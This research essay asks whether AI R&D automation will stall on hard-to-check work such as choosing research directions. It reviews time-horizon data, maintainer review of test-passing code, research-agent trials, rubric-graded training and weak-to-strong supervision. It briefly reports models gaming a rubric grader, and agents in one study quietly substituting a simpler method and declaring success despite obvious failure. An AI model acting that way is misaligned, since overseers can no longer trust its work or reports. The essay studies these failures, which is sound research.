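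Companies may also automate tasks that are hard to check. When checking AI's output costs much more than producing it, Catalini and colleagues expect competition to push companies into using unchecked output. They warn that long-term work such as corporate strategy is easy to fake, because good short-term figures can hide a failure that appears years later. An AI company could likewise let AI choose its research directions without knowing whether it chooses well. Companies may therefore automate some hard-to-check tasks earlier than the selection argument suggests, but this would speed up research only if the AI's choices were good.

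### What remains of Polanyi's point

With a good test, a model can be trained to do a task even if people can't explain how they do it, which gets around Polanyi's paradox that people know more than they can tell. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) contrasts two explanations for the paradox. There may be too much tacit knowledge to write down, or writing it down may be impossible in principle. The paper favours the second. Automation doesn't depend on which is right, because a trained model can have a skill that nobody has written down.

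Polanyi's paradox is still an obstacle when people can't state what makes a result good. The economist Daron Acemoglu, whose work Catalini and colleagues review, calls tasks "hard to learn" if they depend heavily on context and have no objective measure of success. Choosing a research question is a good example. Polanyi described something similar when he argued that even seeing a problem requires an unspoken sense of what would solve it.

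*Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) recounts a 1976 reply by Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI. Simon held that no tacit knowledge is necessary, because a problem is well posed once there is a way to generate candidate solutions and a test that recognises a solution. The paper objects that this only moves the tacit knowledge into the model's learned weights, which now hold the judgment that guides the search. That matters for understanding the skill but does not prevent its automation. A bigger difficulty is that Simon's reply assumes a test exists, and although we can test whether a program is faster, we have no test for whether a question is worth asking.

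### Why the order says little about what comes later

None of the three causes shows that AI will struggle with the remaining tasks. Easily checked tasks would be automated first whether the others followed two years later or fifty. How well AI does on messy work today is better evidence of how it will do on the remaining tasks.

Why these tasks are automated first also affects what it would take to automate the rest. If the main obstacle is training, progress depends on skills carrying over to the remaining tasks or on new ways to score them. If the obstacle is delegating the work to AI, easier briefing or more reliable AI might be enough. And if the gap comes largely from how AI is measured, AI may already be better at the remaining tasks than its record suggests.

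The availability of training data could also explain part of the order. The internet contains vast amounts of code, but few detailed records of how researchers chose between ideas, especially ideas they dropped. Language models wrote fluent essays years before training on verifiable rewards became a major stage, even though, as Wei notes, fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. So plentiful examples can make up for the lack of a score to some extent, at least for fluency. In AlphaEvolve's work on hexagons, by contrast, a good score let AI find solutions that nobody could have put in its training data.

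Task length is another possible explanation. AI does worse on long tasks, and research decisions that take months to judge often belong to long projects. If length is the obstacle, AI should eventually be able to make these decisions as its time horizons grow, but longer horizons on scorable tasks may not help much if the obstacle is the lack of a score.

Studies of other kinds of work suggest more factors that may affect which tasks are automated first. *The Potential Impact of Disruptive AI Innovations on U.S. Occupations* (2025), which reviewed the literature, identified predictability, whether the effort is mental or physical, and whether the work is individual or collaborative. *AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* (2026) suggests that AI can take over a task completely only if there is enough data and the task separates cleanly from other work. Even then, heavy dependence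 on context or social interaction can prevent full automation.

Companies also choose which tasks to work on. In *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, Dubach describes models that are excellent at code and mathematics but give foolish advice on whether to walk 50 metres to a car wash. Anyone can check that answer instantly, so checkability alone doesn't explain the mistake. Karpathy has since added an economic explanation, that expected revenue influences which tasks companies include in training.

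In research, time saved is the equivalent of revenue. *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration*, a forum post, lists tasks that AI companies have good reason to automate first, including writing code, running experiments and looking for anomalies in data. These tasks take up much of a researcher's time and provide plenty of examples or scores for training AI. People also do them at a keyboard, so companies can record their own researchers' work and train AI to imitate it. If choosing a direction takes 5% of a project's time and coding takes half, then by Amdahl's law, making the choice instant would speed up the project by a factor of about 1.05, while making the coding instant would double its speed. A company that wanted to save time would therefore start with coding, even if both were equally easy to automate.

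These explanations are hard to separate because, as Africa notes, the traits tend to occur together. He lists easy verification, clear specification, fast feedback, plentiful training data and few fields to combine. He suspects that scaling up AI alone will not easily overcome some of these differences between tasks. But he also thinks research taste may be largely reasoning and search, in which case it could improve suddenly.

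Owen's interviews for Epoch AI show that we can infer little about the pace of automation from the order in which tasks are automated. In 2024 he spoke to eight AI researchers from companies, universities and nonprofits. They said that planning and forming hypotheses were vital but fairly quick, and that coding and debugging were what took up their time. All eight expected engineering to drive the automation of AI R&D over the following five years.

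They disagreed widely about how fast it would happen. Two expected that within five years agents would write code and run experiments from a plain-language description. One of the two most pessimistic thought a productivity gain of 20 to 50% was an extremely optimistic upper limit. Owen also showed them sample tasks, such as building a different attention mechanism into a model and testing it. Six thought that AI that could do such tasks would automate a substantial part of their work, but six also doubted that AI would reach that level soon.

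Two years later, agents at Anthropic were designing and running their own experiments on a problem people had set. The researchers were right that engineering would be automated first, but most underestimated how quickly AI would learn to do it.

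## How AI performs on work that is hard to specify or score

The selection argument predicts that AI does worse on work that is hard to specify or check. Whether AI is also improving more slowly on such work is a separate question, and it matters much more for a stall. If AI is behind on this work but improving as fast as it is elsewhere, it still reaches any given standard, only later. A lasting stall requires improvement on this work to slow drastically or stop.

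On figures from Kwa and colleagues, the date when AI can do month-long tasks depends more on how fast its time horizon grows than on how long the horizon is at the start. OpenAI's o1 had a horizon of 39 minutes, and on past trends horizons doubled every 218 days. If that continued, AI would reach month-long tasks (167 working hours) about 4.8 years after o1. If the true horizon on realistic work were half as long, reaching them would take 0.6 years longer, and if it were a tenth as long, about two years longer. If horizons instead took twice as long to double, reaching them would take 9.6 years.

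### Messy tasks

Kwa and colleagues looked for both effects in their own test suite in 2025. They listed 16 factors that they expected to make real work harder for AI than test tasks are. Two contractors and a researcher then marked which factors each task had, and the total was the task's "messiness" score. Only about five of the factors concern specification or checking, though the grouping here is not Kwa and colleagues' own:

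| Kind of difficulty | Factors |
|---|---|
| Specification | The instructions leave out part of what counts; a solution can meet the stated conditions and still be useless |
| Checking | The AI has no ready way to check its answer as it works; scoring is not fully automatic; it is hard to tell which effects the AI caused |
| Other | Eleven factors, including scarce resources, irreversible mistakes, opponents who exploit errors, real-time coordination and novel situations |

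AI did worse on messier tasks than their length alone would predict. Each additional messiness factor lowered the average success rate by about 8 percentage points, so a task with five factors would have a success rate about 24 points lower than an equally long task with two. Messiness explained about a quarter of the variation that length did not explain.

On tasks that take people less than an hour, AI success rates rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 on both the messier half of the tasks and the cleaner half. Kwa and colleagues found no sign of a plateau on the messier ones.

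This is good evidence against a stall on moderately messy software tasks in that period, but AI research is much messier. The average task scored 3.2 for messiness, and none scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. If each extra point of messiness kept lowering success rates by about 8 percentage points, they would be 47 to 96 percentage points lower than on an average task of the same length. That extrapolation goes too far beyond the data to be reliable, but it gives an idea of how little the test covers.

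Training on automatically scored tasks became a major stage of model development only in 2025, so most of these models came before the change that, according to the selection argument, should open up a gap. The 8-point penalty may also be too large, because Kwa and colleagues chose factors that they already believed AI struggled with. They warn that the penalty may not apply to models released much later.

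Real work is hard for AI partly because the AI lacks context. Kwa and colleagues also tested AI on a small set of real issues from METR's own code. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix these issues as the people who maintained the code. The AI did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, which was worse than the maintainers' times would predict. So in this case the AI was roughly like a skilled newcomer, and better briefing might help it as much as it would help a person.

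### Code that passes its tests

Software offers a cleaner comparison because the same piece of work can be assessed in two ways. An automatic test checks whether a program does what it should. A maintainer, who decides which changes an open-source project accepts, also cares whether the code is readable, follows the project's conventions and leaves everything else working.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) evaluated AI-written code on 18 tasks. Code that passed all the tests still needed an estimated 26 minutes of work on average before a project could accept it, about a third of the 1.3 hours the original developer had taken for the whole task. The estimates were rough, and the reviewers were not the original developers.

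In a larger METR study from March 2026, *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main*, four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes. Five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025 had written the changes to address issues from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark built from real software problems. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. They did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change. To allow for the maintainers' inconsistency, METR divided each model's approval rate by the human rate, so a model with a 34% approval rate scored 50%.

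By this measure, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. The table shows how far maintainers' approval fell short of the test results, first in level and then in yearly improvement, with standard errors in brackets:

| Sample | Shortfall in level (percentage points) | Shortfall in improvement (points per year) |
|---|---|---|
| All five models | 24.2 (2.7) | 9.6 (5.5) |
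| Only models that were the best at release | 20.6 (3.0) | 4.1 (12.1) |
| Issues from scikit-learn | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Issues from Sphinx | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |

The gap between maintainer approval and test results is large and appears in every row, but the difference in how fast they improve is much less certain. For all five models, the 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from about −1 to 20 points a year, so it includes zero. On the scikit-learn project, maintainer approval even appears to have risen faster than the test results. METR describes the evidence that approval is improving more slowly as weak.

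Models can also improve in ways that an approval rate doesn't show. The share of changes that maintainers approved hardly rose between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4. But on many issues where the older model failed the tests, the newer one failed only on code quality, a much smaller fault. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on code quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker at it than Anthropic's models, which suggests that code quality depends on how a developer trains its models, not just on general capability.

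The study doesn't show that AI cannot meet maintainers' standards. The models had one attempt each and received no feedback, whereas a human developer would usually revise a rejected change. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later models may do better.

More recent results measure performance at only one date, so they can't show how fast models are improving. According to the software vendor Hyrax (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored 13.4% on the hardest part of FrontierCode, a benchmark that the AI company Cognition published in June. More than 20 maintainers spent over 40 hours on each task turning their own standards into criteria. The score is low, but it comes from tasks selected for their difficulty.

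### Software projects that would take people years

Huge jobs that AI can check for itself are at the other extreme. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes AI agents working on two software projects that its author thought would take a person between 3 and 30 years. The agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on them, although the code quality was low. The agents were also given a hard AI research task with an equally clear score, improving something that people had already optimised well, and made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress. They were bad at finding good ideas and choosing which to pursue, and spent most of their time on small adjustments.

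The software projects went well because the agents could write their own tests and keep improving the program until it passed them. A bad decision showed up as a failed test, so mistakes rarely ruined the project. The author estimated that in March 2026 the 50% time horizon for easily checked software that needs no new ideas was between a month and several years. That was about 20 times the horizon on METR's test suite, and he had expected a factor of 4. At the pace of 2025, when METR's horizons doubled about every three and a half months, a 20-fold increase would take about 15 months.

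METR's tasks have clear scores too, so this gap is between two kinds of scorable work. The author attributes it largely to whether AI can check its own progress during the task. He thinks performance drops sharply from tasks that AI can check as it works to tasks that only its developers can score, and much less from those to tasks that are hard for anyone to check. If he is right, ordinary benchmarks are a better guide to hard-to-check work than the selection argument implies, and the browser and compiler feats are a worse guide. But the long-horizon tasks also needed few new ideas, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of checking.

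His observations on the rate of improvement are mixed. He thinks AI has poor taste and judgment in many fields, especially those where reinforcement learning is difficult, and that both are improving "substantially slower" than its general ability to carry out tasks. One explanation he offers is that taste comes mostly from the initial training on text, where progress may be two to three times slower than AI progress overall. This is an impression from his own work, not a measurement, but it is the most direct support here for the claim that the selection side depends on.

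On the other hand, he estimates that the time horizon for randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies is only a half to a third of the horizon on METR's suite, and he doesn't see that gap growing quickly. Work inside a company is presumably messier than METR's tasks. If the ratio stays constant and horizons keep doubling every three and a half months, AI will reach any given horizon on company work about four to six months later than on METR's tasks.

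A widening gap between easy-to-check work and other work also doesn't have to mean that the other work is going badly. The author believes that horizons on easily checked software tasks are now growing faster than exponentially, because an AI that can notice and fix its mistakes can keep working almost indefinitely. That would widen the gap even if progress on everything else continued at its old pace. Despite this gap, he almost doubled his probability that AI will fully automate AI R&D by the end of 2028, from around 15% in his earlier forecast to a little under 30%.

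Poor judgment also made the agents less efficient, but not useless. When the author had them work on AI safety research, their bad choices were his biggest obstacle, but he could often compensate by having them do the project much more thoroughly than a person would. This let them complete fairly straightforward tasks that would have taken a person between a day and a few weeks.

### Whole research projects

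Peer review, the usual way to judge research, is an unreliable measure of how well AI does it. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS has twice had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed about whether to accept roughly a quarter of them, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the first accepted. AI can also write papers cheaply, so a developer can submit many and publicise only the successes. If each weak paper has an independent 20% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits three has a 49% chance of getting at least one accepted.

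Outsiders often can't check the results either. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 automated research systems and found that 83% came with public code. Only 38% came with the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run, and only 38% came with any account of how the developers checked that a result was new.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central research questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions, gave each to an AI agent, and asked researchers who had written the submissions to grade the results. These reviewers had spent months on the question and knew it far better than an ordinary referee would. The agent could not look up the answer because it was not yet public. One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about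 detecting when the data that a certain kind of model receives no longer resembles its training data.

The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and additional computing power for experiments. They did all of the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, with almost no help. But the reviewers clearly rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

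Both reviewers found the agents' initial hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. But the agents tested these hypotheses on small, artificial or hand-picked data and gave up on them too soon. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and then wrote a paper arguing that no detector of the kind it had looked for could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed it, called that conclusion "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

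A lack of checking can't fully explain these failures. The agents had access to AI reviewers, which found many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents' own reviewing process rejected every draft over about fifteen rounds. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but neither started over. They gave fatal and minor criticisms about equal weight. So even a task that comes with criticism can be hard for AI if it requires judging which criticism matters. It is less clear how good the AI reviewers were, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate.

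A repeat of the second project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software failed in much the same way, though this agent did find realistic data to work with. Like the Claude agents, it managed its budget badly. They had left more than half of their money unspent, while GPT-5.6 Sol used up its $3,000 in just over two days.

The reviewers knew they were grading AI, and this may have made them harsher. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) describes a survey in which 85% of respondents said they would probably accept a person's change to a software project's documentation without asking for an explanation. Only 67% said the same about an AI's change that had passed the same checks. Bias of this size could get a borderline paper rejected, but it is unlikely to explain scores of 1 and 2. Both papers also exceeded the conference's page limit, which would have disqualified them whoever reviewed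 them.

Kirgis and colleagues disclose a bias, since some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. But the group made predictions before the results came in, and it was too pessimistic on one point: nine of eleven respondents expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not fix. The median respondent gave the papers a 30% chance of at least a weak acceptance. Two projects are too few to estimate how often agents would fail, and Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much progress at AI companies depends on such open-ended research.

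An older set of attempts offers a rough comparison over time. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) had models from 2025 try to take four machine-learning projects from idea to finished paper. Three failed while the AI was implementing or evaluating the idea. The fourth found that a proposed method for detecting attempts to get around a model's safety training doesn't work well. Its paper was accepted at a conference for research with AI as first author, which took 48 of 254 valid submissions. People chose the four ideas after consulting the researchers whose papers the ideas built on, ended most of the failed experiments, and toned down exaggerated claims in the text.

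Many of the failures that Trehan and Chopra describe were in engineering. For example, when a training run hit a time limit after 1% of its steps, the coding agent replaced the method it was supposed to test with a simpler, standard one. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study, which used models at least a generation newer, completed all the engineering. Agents in both studies showed weak judgment about experiments, which fits the idea that AI is improving more slowly at such judgment than at engineering.

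But that comparison is loose, and the models' judgment did change in some ways. Trehan and Chopra's models tended to declare success despite obvious failure. Kirgis and colleagues' agents dropped their more attractive claims when the evidence went against them, if anything too readily, and the final papers contained no invented results. Both studies also use acceptance as the main test, so an agent could get much better at research and still fail. In trial runs, Claude Opus 4.8 produced worse papers without extended reasoning than with it, so at least one of the methods that have improved AI elsewhere also improves its open-ended research.

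Anthropic's figures are more favourable. *When AI builds itself* reports that by April 2026, Claude's research decisions beat the researchers' in 64% of comparisons. How much this means depends on which decisions were compared and who judged them. Suppose Claude is as good as the researchers on ordinary decisions, winning 50% of the time, but wins 78% of the time on decisions they got wrong. An even mix of the two would give 64%. The figure would be much more impressive if the decisions were sampled at random and the judges did not know which were Claude's.

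The result is also compatible with the failures in Kirgis and colleagues' study, because an AI could be good at choosing between two experiments and still carry on with a hopeless project for days. A comparison of decisions gives the AI a decision to make, whereas an agent running its own project has to notice when a decision is needed, for instance that a tenth rejection is a reason to start again.

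Anthropic has also pointed to Claude's rising success rate on "open-ended" coding sessions. Unlike most of the evidence here, this bears on how fast AI is improving. But Kirgis and colleagues note that a language model judged whether the sessions had succeeded. Their own AI reviewers mostly gave a "weak reject" to papers that the experts rejected outright, so a model may be too generous when it judges open-ended work. If the judge were equally generous throughout, the trend would still be informative, but a judge that shares the weaknesses of newer models could miss more of their mistakes.

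### Measuring more than length

A list of research tasks could show more systematically than a few case studies where AI is behind. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes one, modelled on O\*NET, a US database that breaks about 1,000 jobs into tasks. It divides AI R&D into more than sixty tasks in six categories and rates each on the 0-to-5 scale that Anthropic later adopted for its automation index.

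Finding that the tasks with low ratings are also hard to check would be weak evidence for the selection argument, because the scale makes that pattern likely anyway. The ratings depend on how much people are still involved. At level 2, for example, a person reviews everything. If a task's results are hard to check, people will probably stay closely involved even when the AI does the task well, which is enough to keep the rating low. The ratings are also Epoch AI's own judgments, which it describes as quite subjective, and a rater who already believes the selection argument might rate hard-to-check tasks lower.

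The list would be more useful if one group rated how well AI does each task, another rated how easy each task is to check, and both repeated their ratings every few months. The ratings would then show whether AI was improving more slowly on the hard-to-check tasks. Epoch AI has already made this easier by splitting up tasks whose parts AI might take over at very different times. It was especially careful with tasks that call for taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a particular training method.

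Time horizons have a related weakness because they measure a task's difficulty only by its length. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty rises unevenly with length. Tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

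Kwa and colleagues found that AI succeeds less often on messy tasks than on clean tasks of the same length. A test suite with too many clean tasks at each length will therefore overestimate AI's horizon on real work. One proposed remedy is to record several attributes of every task and see which best predict success. These could include length, how hard the result is to check, what the work costs, what somebody would pay for it, and how much information a person has to give the AI along the way.

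A task attribute is useful for forecasting if researchers can measure it before AI can do the task, people can interpret it, and it has a steady trend over time. Together, the attributes should account for most of what makes tasks hard. Some plausible attributes fail, such as price, which was a poor guide to a job's difficulty for AI in SWE-Lancer, OpenAI's benchmark of freelance software jobs.

The combined cost of human and AI labour may work better. People could do the test tasks with whatever AI tools they normally use, which matters now that few developers are willing to work without them. But AI labour keeps getting cheaper, so the same cost means something different each year. Forecasters could account for this by keeping separate sets of tasks for different dates. Using many attributes also has a disadvantage, because most people have a sense of how long real tasks take, but nobody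 has a sense of how tasks are distributed across eight attributes at once.

With more than one attribute, level and rate become two separate things to estimate. In Kwa and colleagues' model, the chance that an AI with time horizon h completes a task of length t is:

P(success) = logistic(β · (log h − log t))

The logistic function turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A simple extension, which is not part of their model, subtracts a penalty γ for each point m on a scale of how hard the task is to check:

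P(success) = logistic(β · (log h − log t) − γ · m)

If γ is above zero, AI does worse on hard-to-check tasks than on others of the same length. When γ is 0.7 times β, one more point of m makes a task as hard as one twice as long (e^0.7 ≈ 2), and AI masters it one doubling time later. That delay stays the same as long as γ does not change from one generation of models to the next. Progress on a hard-to-check task stops only if γ · m grows as fast as β · log h, so that the penalty cancels the gains from a longer horizon.

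Estimating how γ changes would require successive models to attempt the same hard-to-check tasks, with judges who don't know which model did the work. Kirgis and colleagues plan to extend their test to more papers and to newer models, including Claude Opus 5. Unpublished papers become less useful for the test once they are published, so each round needs new questions. Part of any change in the scores will therefore come from the questions rather than the models.

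## How hard-to-check work could become automatable

Automating coding speeds up the automation of hard-to-check work only if the extra research it allows produces AI that is better at such work. Developers have four ways to build such AI. They can rely on skills learned from checkable tasks to carry over, let models grade work against written criteria, have AI build new training environments, or train models on records of researchers at work.

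### Skills that carry over

The easiest route would be for skills to carry over from easy-to-check work, because developers would not have to score hard-to-check work. A model that practises on thousands of coding and mathematics problems learns to plan, notice its mistakes and try another approach. It may then do the same on tasks that nobody can score.

Skills carry over from some scorable tasks to others. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) describes further training of Moonshot AI's coding model Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 coding tasks with hidden tests. The model then scored 4.7 to 20 percentage points higher on all six outside benchmarks, though these also tested coding.

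Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, tested whether skills also carry over to open-ended work. They trained copies of a small language model on 5,000 prompts each and varied only the prompts and the source of the score. For questions with known answers, a verifier checked the final answer. For open-ended conversation, the score came from a reward model, a separate model that has learned from human choices which responses people prefer. These are some of the results, in per cent:

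| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics, with a verifier | 79.8 | 29.9 |
| Questions from many subjects, with a verifier | 77.6 | 35.1 |
| Conversation, with a reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 |

Training on mathematics improved conversation by 25.6 points, 45% of the 56.9 points gained by training on conversation directly. A model trained on 46 times as many checkable questions scored only 30.3, so adding more questions did not close the gap. Training on conversation improved mathematics nearly as much as training on mathematics did.

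Some of the 45% may not reflect deeper skill, because the model started at 4.3% and could gain a lot just by learning to give a usable answer. The judge of the conversations was also a model, and it may have given high scores to the same traits as the reward model. Much larger models might carry over more of what they learn to open-ended work. Still, the experiment suggests that practice on checkable tasks helps with open-ended work but levels off well short of what direct feedback achieves.

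AI's fluent writing is not better evidence for this route, as Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) explain in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute. People can judge writing fairly reliably, so developers can train for it directly. The difficult cases are those where human judgment is systematically wrong. Bowkis and colleagues add that in these cases developers cannot even measure how much skill has carried over, because they lack the reliable score they would need.

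### Rubrics and model graders

A rubric is a list of criteria for good work, such as "proposes an experiment that could prove the idea wrong". A person or a model writes the rubric, a model grades each attempt against it, and reinforcement learning uses the grade like any other score.

A model can learn from its own grades if it is better at judging work than at producing it. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) found such a gap in fiction. Two small models each wrote several stories for the same prompt and picked the best by comparing them in pairs. A stronger model preferred the chosen stories to the small models' ordinary output. The advantage grew with the number of stories to choose from and was larger for the bigger of the two small models.

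Using this judgment to train a model is harder. Motwani and colleagues trained a model on a fixed rubric. Its grades rose almost to the maximum, but its win rate against the original model levelled off within a few hundred steps, as it increasingly learned to satisfy the grader rather than to write well.

They then had the grader compare attempts in pairs instead of giving each an absolute score. They also had the training add a new criterion every 100 steps, which counted for half of the total score, so that the criteria changed before the model could learn to exploit them. The model kept improving for more than 1,000 steps, and people preferred its stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time. The grader was a frozen copy of the original model throughout, so the training didn't need a stronger AI to judge the stories.

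This is the best evidence here that developers can train AI to do work that has no test. But a reader can judge a story by reading it, while a research proposal may read well and still produce nothing useful. *IdeaScientist* (2026), which trains agents to come up with research ideas, warns that a single rubric for a whole proposal invites gaming and does little to show which part was at fault. It uses a separate rubric and a human example for each stage of the work. This makes the feedback more precise, but nobody carries out the proposals, so the score still measures how good they look.

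Graders can also share the blind spots of the models they grade. Suppose 30% of an AI's proposals have a serious flaw, and a grader accepts every sound proposal and misses one flaw in ten at random. About 4% of the accepted proposals are then flawed. If the grader instead misses half of the flaws because of a shared blind spot, and one in ten of the others, about 19% of the accepted proposals are flawed. Adding more copies of the same grader would catch none of the flaws in the shared blind spot.

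Even automatic tests have this problem if the same reasoning produced both the test and the reference answer. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes tests that rejected every correct answer because they contained the same mistake as the reference answer. These shared mistakes were the main reason tasks wrongly appeared too hard for any agent. The developers now trust that a task is hard only after an independent check that puts the expected answer back into the original problem, and there is no equivalent check for grading a research direction.

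### Environments that AI builds

If training needs tasks with scores, AI could supply both. Cai, Saeidi and Behl (2026), in *ML-AutoResearch*, built a system that does this for machine-learning research without human help. OpenAI's GPT-5 generated the environments as follows:

1. It proposed 1,000 research topics, such as detecting anomalies in tables of data.
2. For each topic it wrote a task and named a suitable dataset. The system looked for a match on Hugging Face, a site where people share datasets and models, and dropped 86 topics for lack of a valid one.
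3. For the remaining 914 it wrote starter code with a simple working solution, the baseline, and a program to score attempts at improving on it.
4. GPT-5 then tried out each environment. If the code crashed or returned no usable score, GPT-5 repaired it or wrote it again.

After repeated repairs, 555 environments passed and 359 did not. To pass, an environment only had to run from start to finish and return a finite number, and nobody checked whether that number measured anything worthwhile.

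Cai and colleagues then had GPT-5 attempt each of the 555 tasks up to 256 times:

| Result | Tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Consistently improved on the baseline | 175 | 31.5% |
| Improved on it in some attempts | 185 | 33.3% |
| Produced valid solutions but never improved on it | 123 | 22.2% |
| Produced no valid solution | 72 | 13.0% |

Cai and colleagues take this spread as a sign that the tasks reach the limit of GPT-5's ability. The 185 tasks with mixed results support this interpretation, and are also the most useful for reinforcement learning, which needs both successes and failures. The 195 tasks on which GPT-5 never beat the baseline are harder to interpret, because the check for passing could not distinguish between possible explanations. Some tasks may be difficult, but others may have a faulty scoring program or a baseline that is already about as good as the data allow.

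Cai and colleagues trained much smaller models to imitate about 17,000 of GPT-5's better attempts in the environments. The small models' average scores on MLGym, a separate set of machine-learning research tasks, rose by 6 to 9%. Two of them also improved when they imitated a mid-sized open model instead, so the gains do not depend entirely on a leading model. However, imitation mainly helps weaker models catch up. Surpassing the best existing model would require that model to practise in the environments and learn from its own scores, which Cai and colleagues did not test.

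These environments increase the number of tasks that can be scored, but they do not by themselves extend to vague ones. Each supplies a question, a dataset and a procedure that gives any attempt a numerical score, so the agent never has to decide what is worth measuring. It does practise debugging, planning experiments and deciding what to try next, which is more of the research process than a typical coding exercise covers.

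*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI can make that decision. The team, mostly from Meta's research lab FAIR, asked an agent to create benchmarks for AI research agents and revise them over ten rounds. A good benchmark had to be valid and hard. Without human direction, the agent produced a benchmark on which Claude Opus 5 scored 98%. When a person stated the aim in one sentence, the agent produced two benchmarks on which Claude scored 83% and 91%. With detailed instructions and a hand-picked set of sources, it produced harder versions, and the scores fell to 66% and 84%.

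The experiment is small, with only one unaided run and one agent designing the benchmarks, and Li and colleagues expect the results to change as models improve. Still, it suggests that in late 2026 the bottleneck in building environments for vaguer work was the specification. AI could write and run the benchmark, but it needed people to say in detail what the benchmark should test.

Two of the benchmarks are a more hopeful sign for this route because they score a kind of judgment. One uses records such as failed clinical trials to test whether an AI avoids proposing ideas that researchers have already pursued and abandoned. The other tests whether an AI can tell if researchers have answered a reviewer's criticism of their paper. In both, the correct answer comes from what people later found or concluded. Later evidence can therefore be used to score some questions that nobody could have scored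 at the time. This works only for ideas that somebody tried, and the scores include any mistakes people made in judging those ideas.

### Records of researchers at work

A company could also record how its researchers work, including which experiments they considered, which they ran and why they gave up on ideas. A model could learn from these records to imitate the researchers' decisions, or to predict which experiments will succeed. Good predictions would be especially valuable because they would provide a quick score for choices that otherwise take months to judge.

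Such records are scarce, but automated research could supply more. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an Anthropic study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, points out that AI agents record every failed attempt by default, so each automated project produces training data for the next. This is a real feedback loop, but the records show how AI makes research decisions, which is the skill it needs to improve. The records are most useful when they also show how each decision turned out.

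The clearest result so far concerns vague instructions rather than research judgment. Li and colleagues used records of people working with coding agents to build simulated users that reveal their requirements gradually, change their minds and report faults, then trained models to work with them. On software tasks that involve such exchanges, a small model's success rate rose from 6% to 21%, and a larger one's from 35% to 39%. Developers can evidently use such records to train models to handle incomplete instructions. But the score still came from an ordinary test of the finished program, so the experiment doesn't show whether records can substitute for a test where none exists.

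Another limit of imitation is that a model that copies researchers also copies their mistakes. If the researchers are poor judges of new ideas, training the model on more records of their choices will not improve its judgment. This may not matter much for automation at first, because AI that chose experiments as well as a typical researcher would already remove a large bottleneck.

### Anthropic's automated researchers

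Wen and colleagues' experiment, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, shows how far AI agents can get on an open research question once people have defined a score for progress. The experiment, cited earlier as evidence about the pace of research, is also relevant here because the agents were looking for a way to train AI on work that its supervisors cannot judge well.

The problem is called weak-to-strong supervision. People may one day have to train AI systems whose work they can't reliably assess. To study this in miniature, researchers let a small, weak model label examples and train a stronger model on those imperfect labels. The question is whether the strong model merely copies its teacher's errors or learns to do better. Because the researchers have the correct answers and keep them hidden, they can score the result:

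performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Here the ceiling is the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 75%, and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered 0.75 of the gap between the teacher and the ceiling.

Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel on judging which of two chat responses is better. Each started from a different, loosely described research direction, and they shared findings and code. They recovered 0.97 of the gap on held-out examples, compared with 0.23 for the human baseline. That baseline was not very demanding, because the two researchers behind it only tuned four methods from earlier papers. The agents also had access to the code for those methods. The experiment therefore shows that agents can greatly improve on known methods, but it is weaker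 evidence of how they compare with researchers free to pursue their own ideas.

The feedback argument depends more on whether the methods work elsewhere. Wen and colleagues tested two of them on new datasets, adjusting only their settings. The best method worked for both mathematics and code. The other worked for mathematics but failed for code because it relied on abilities that the strong model lacked in coding.

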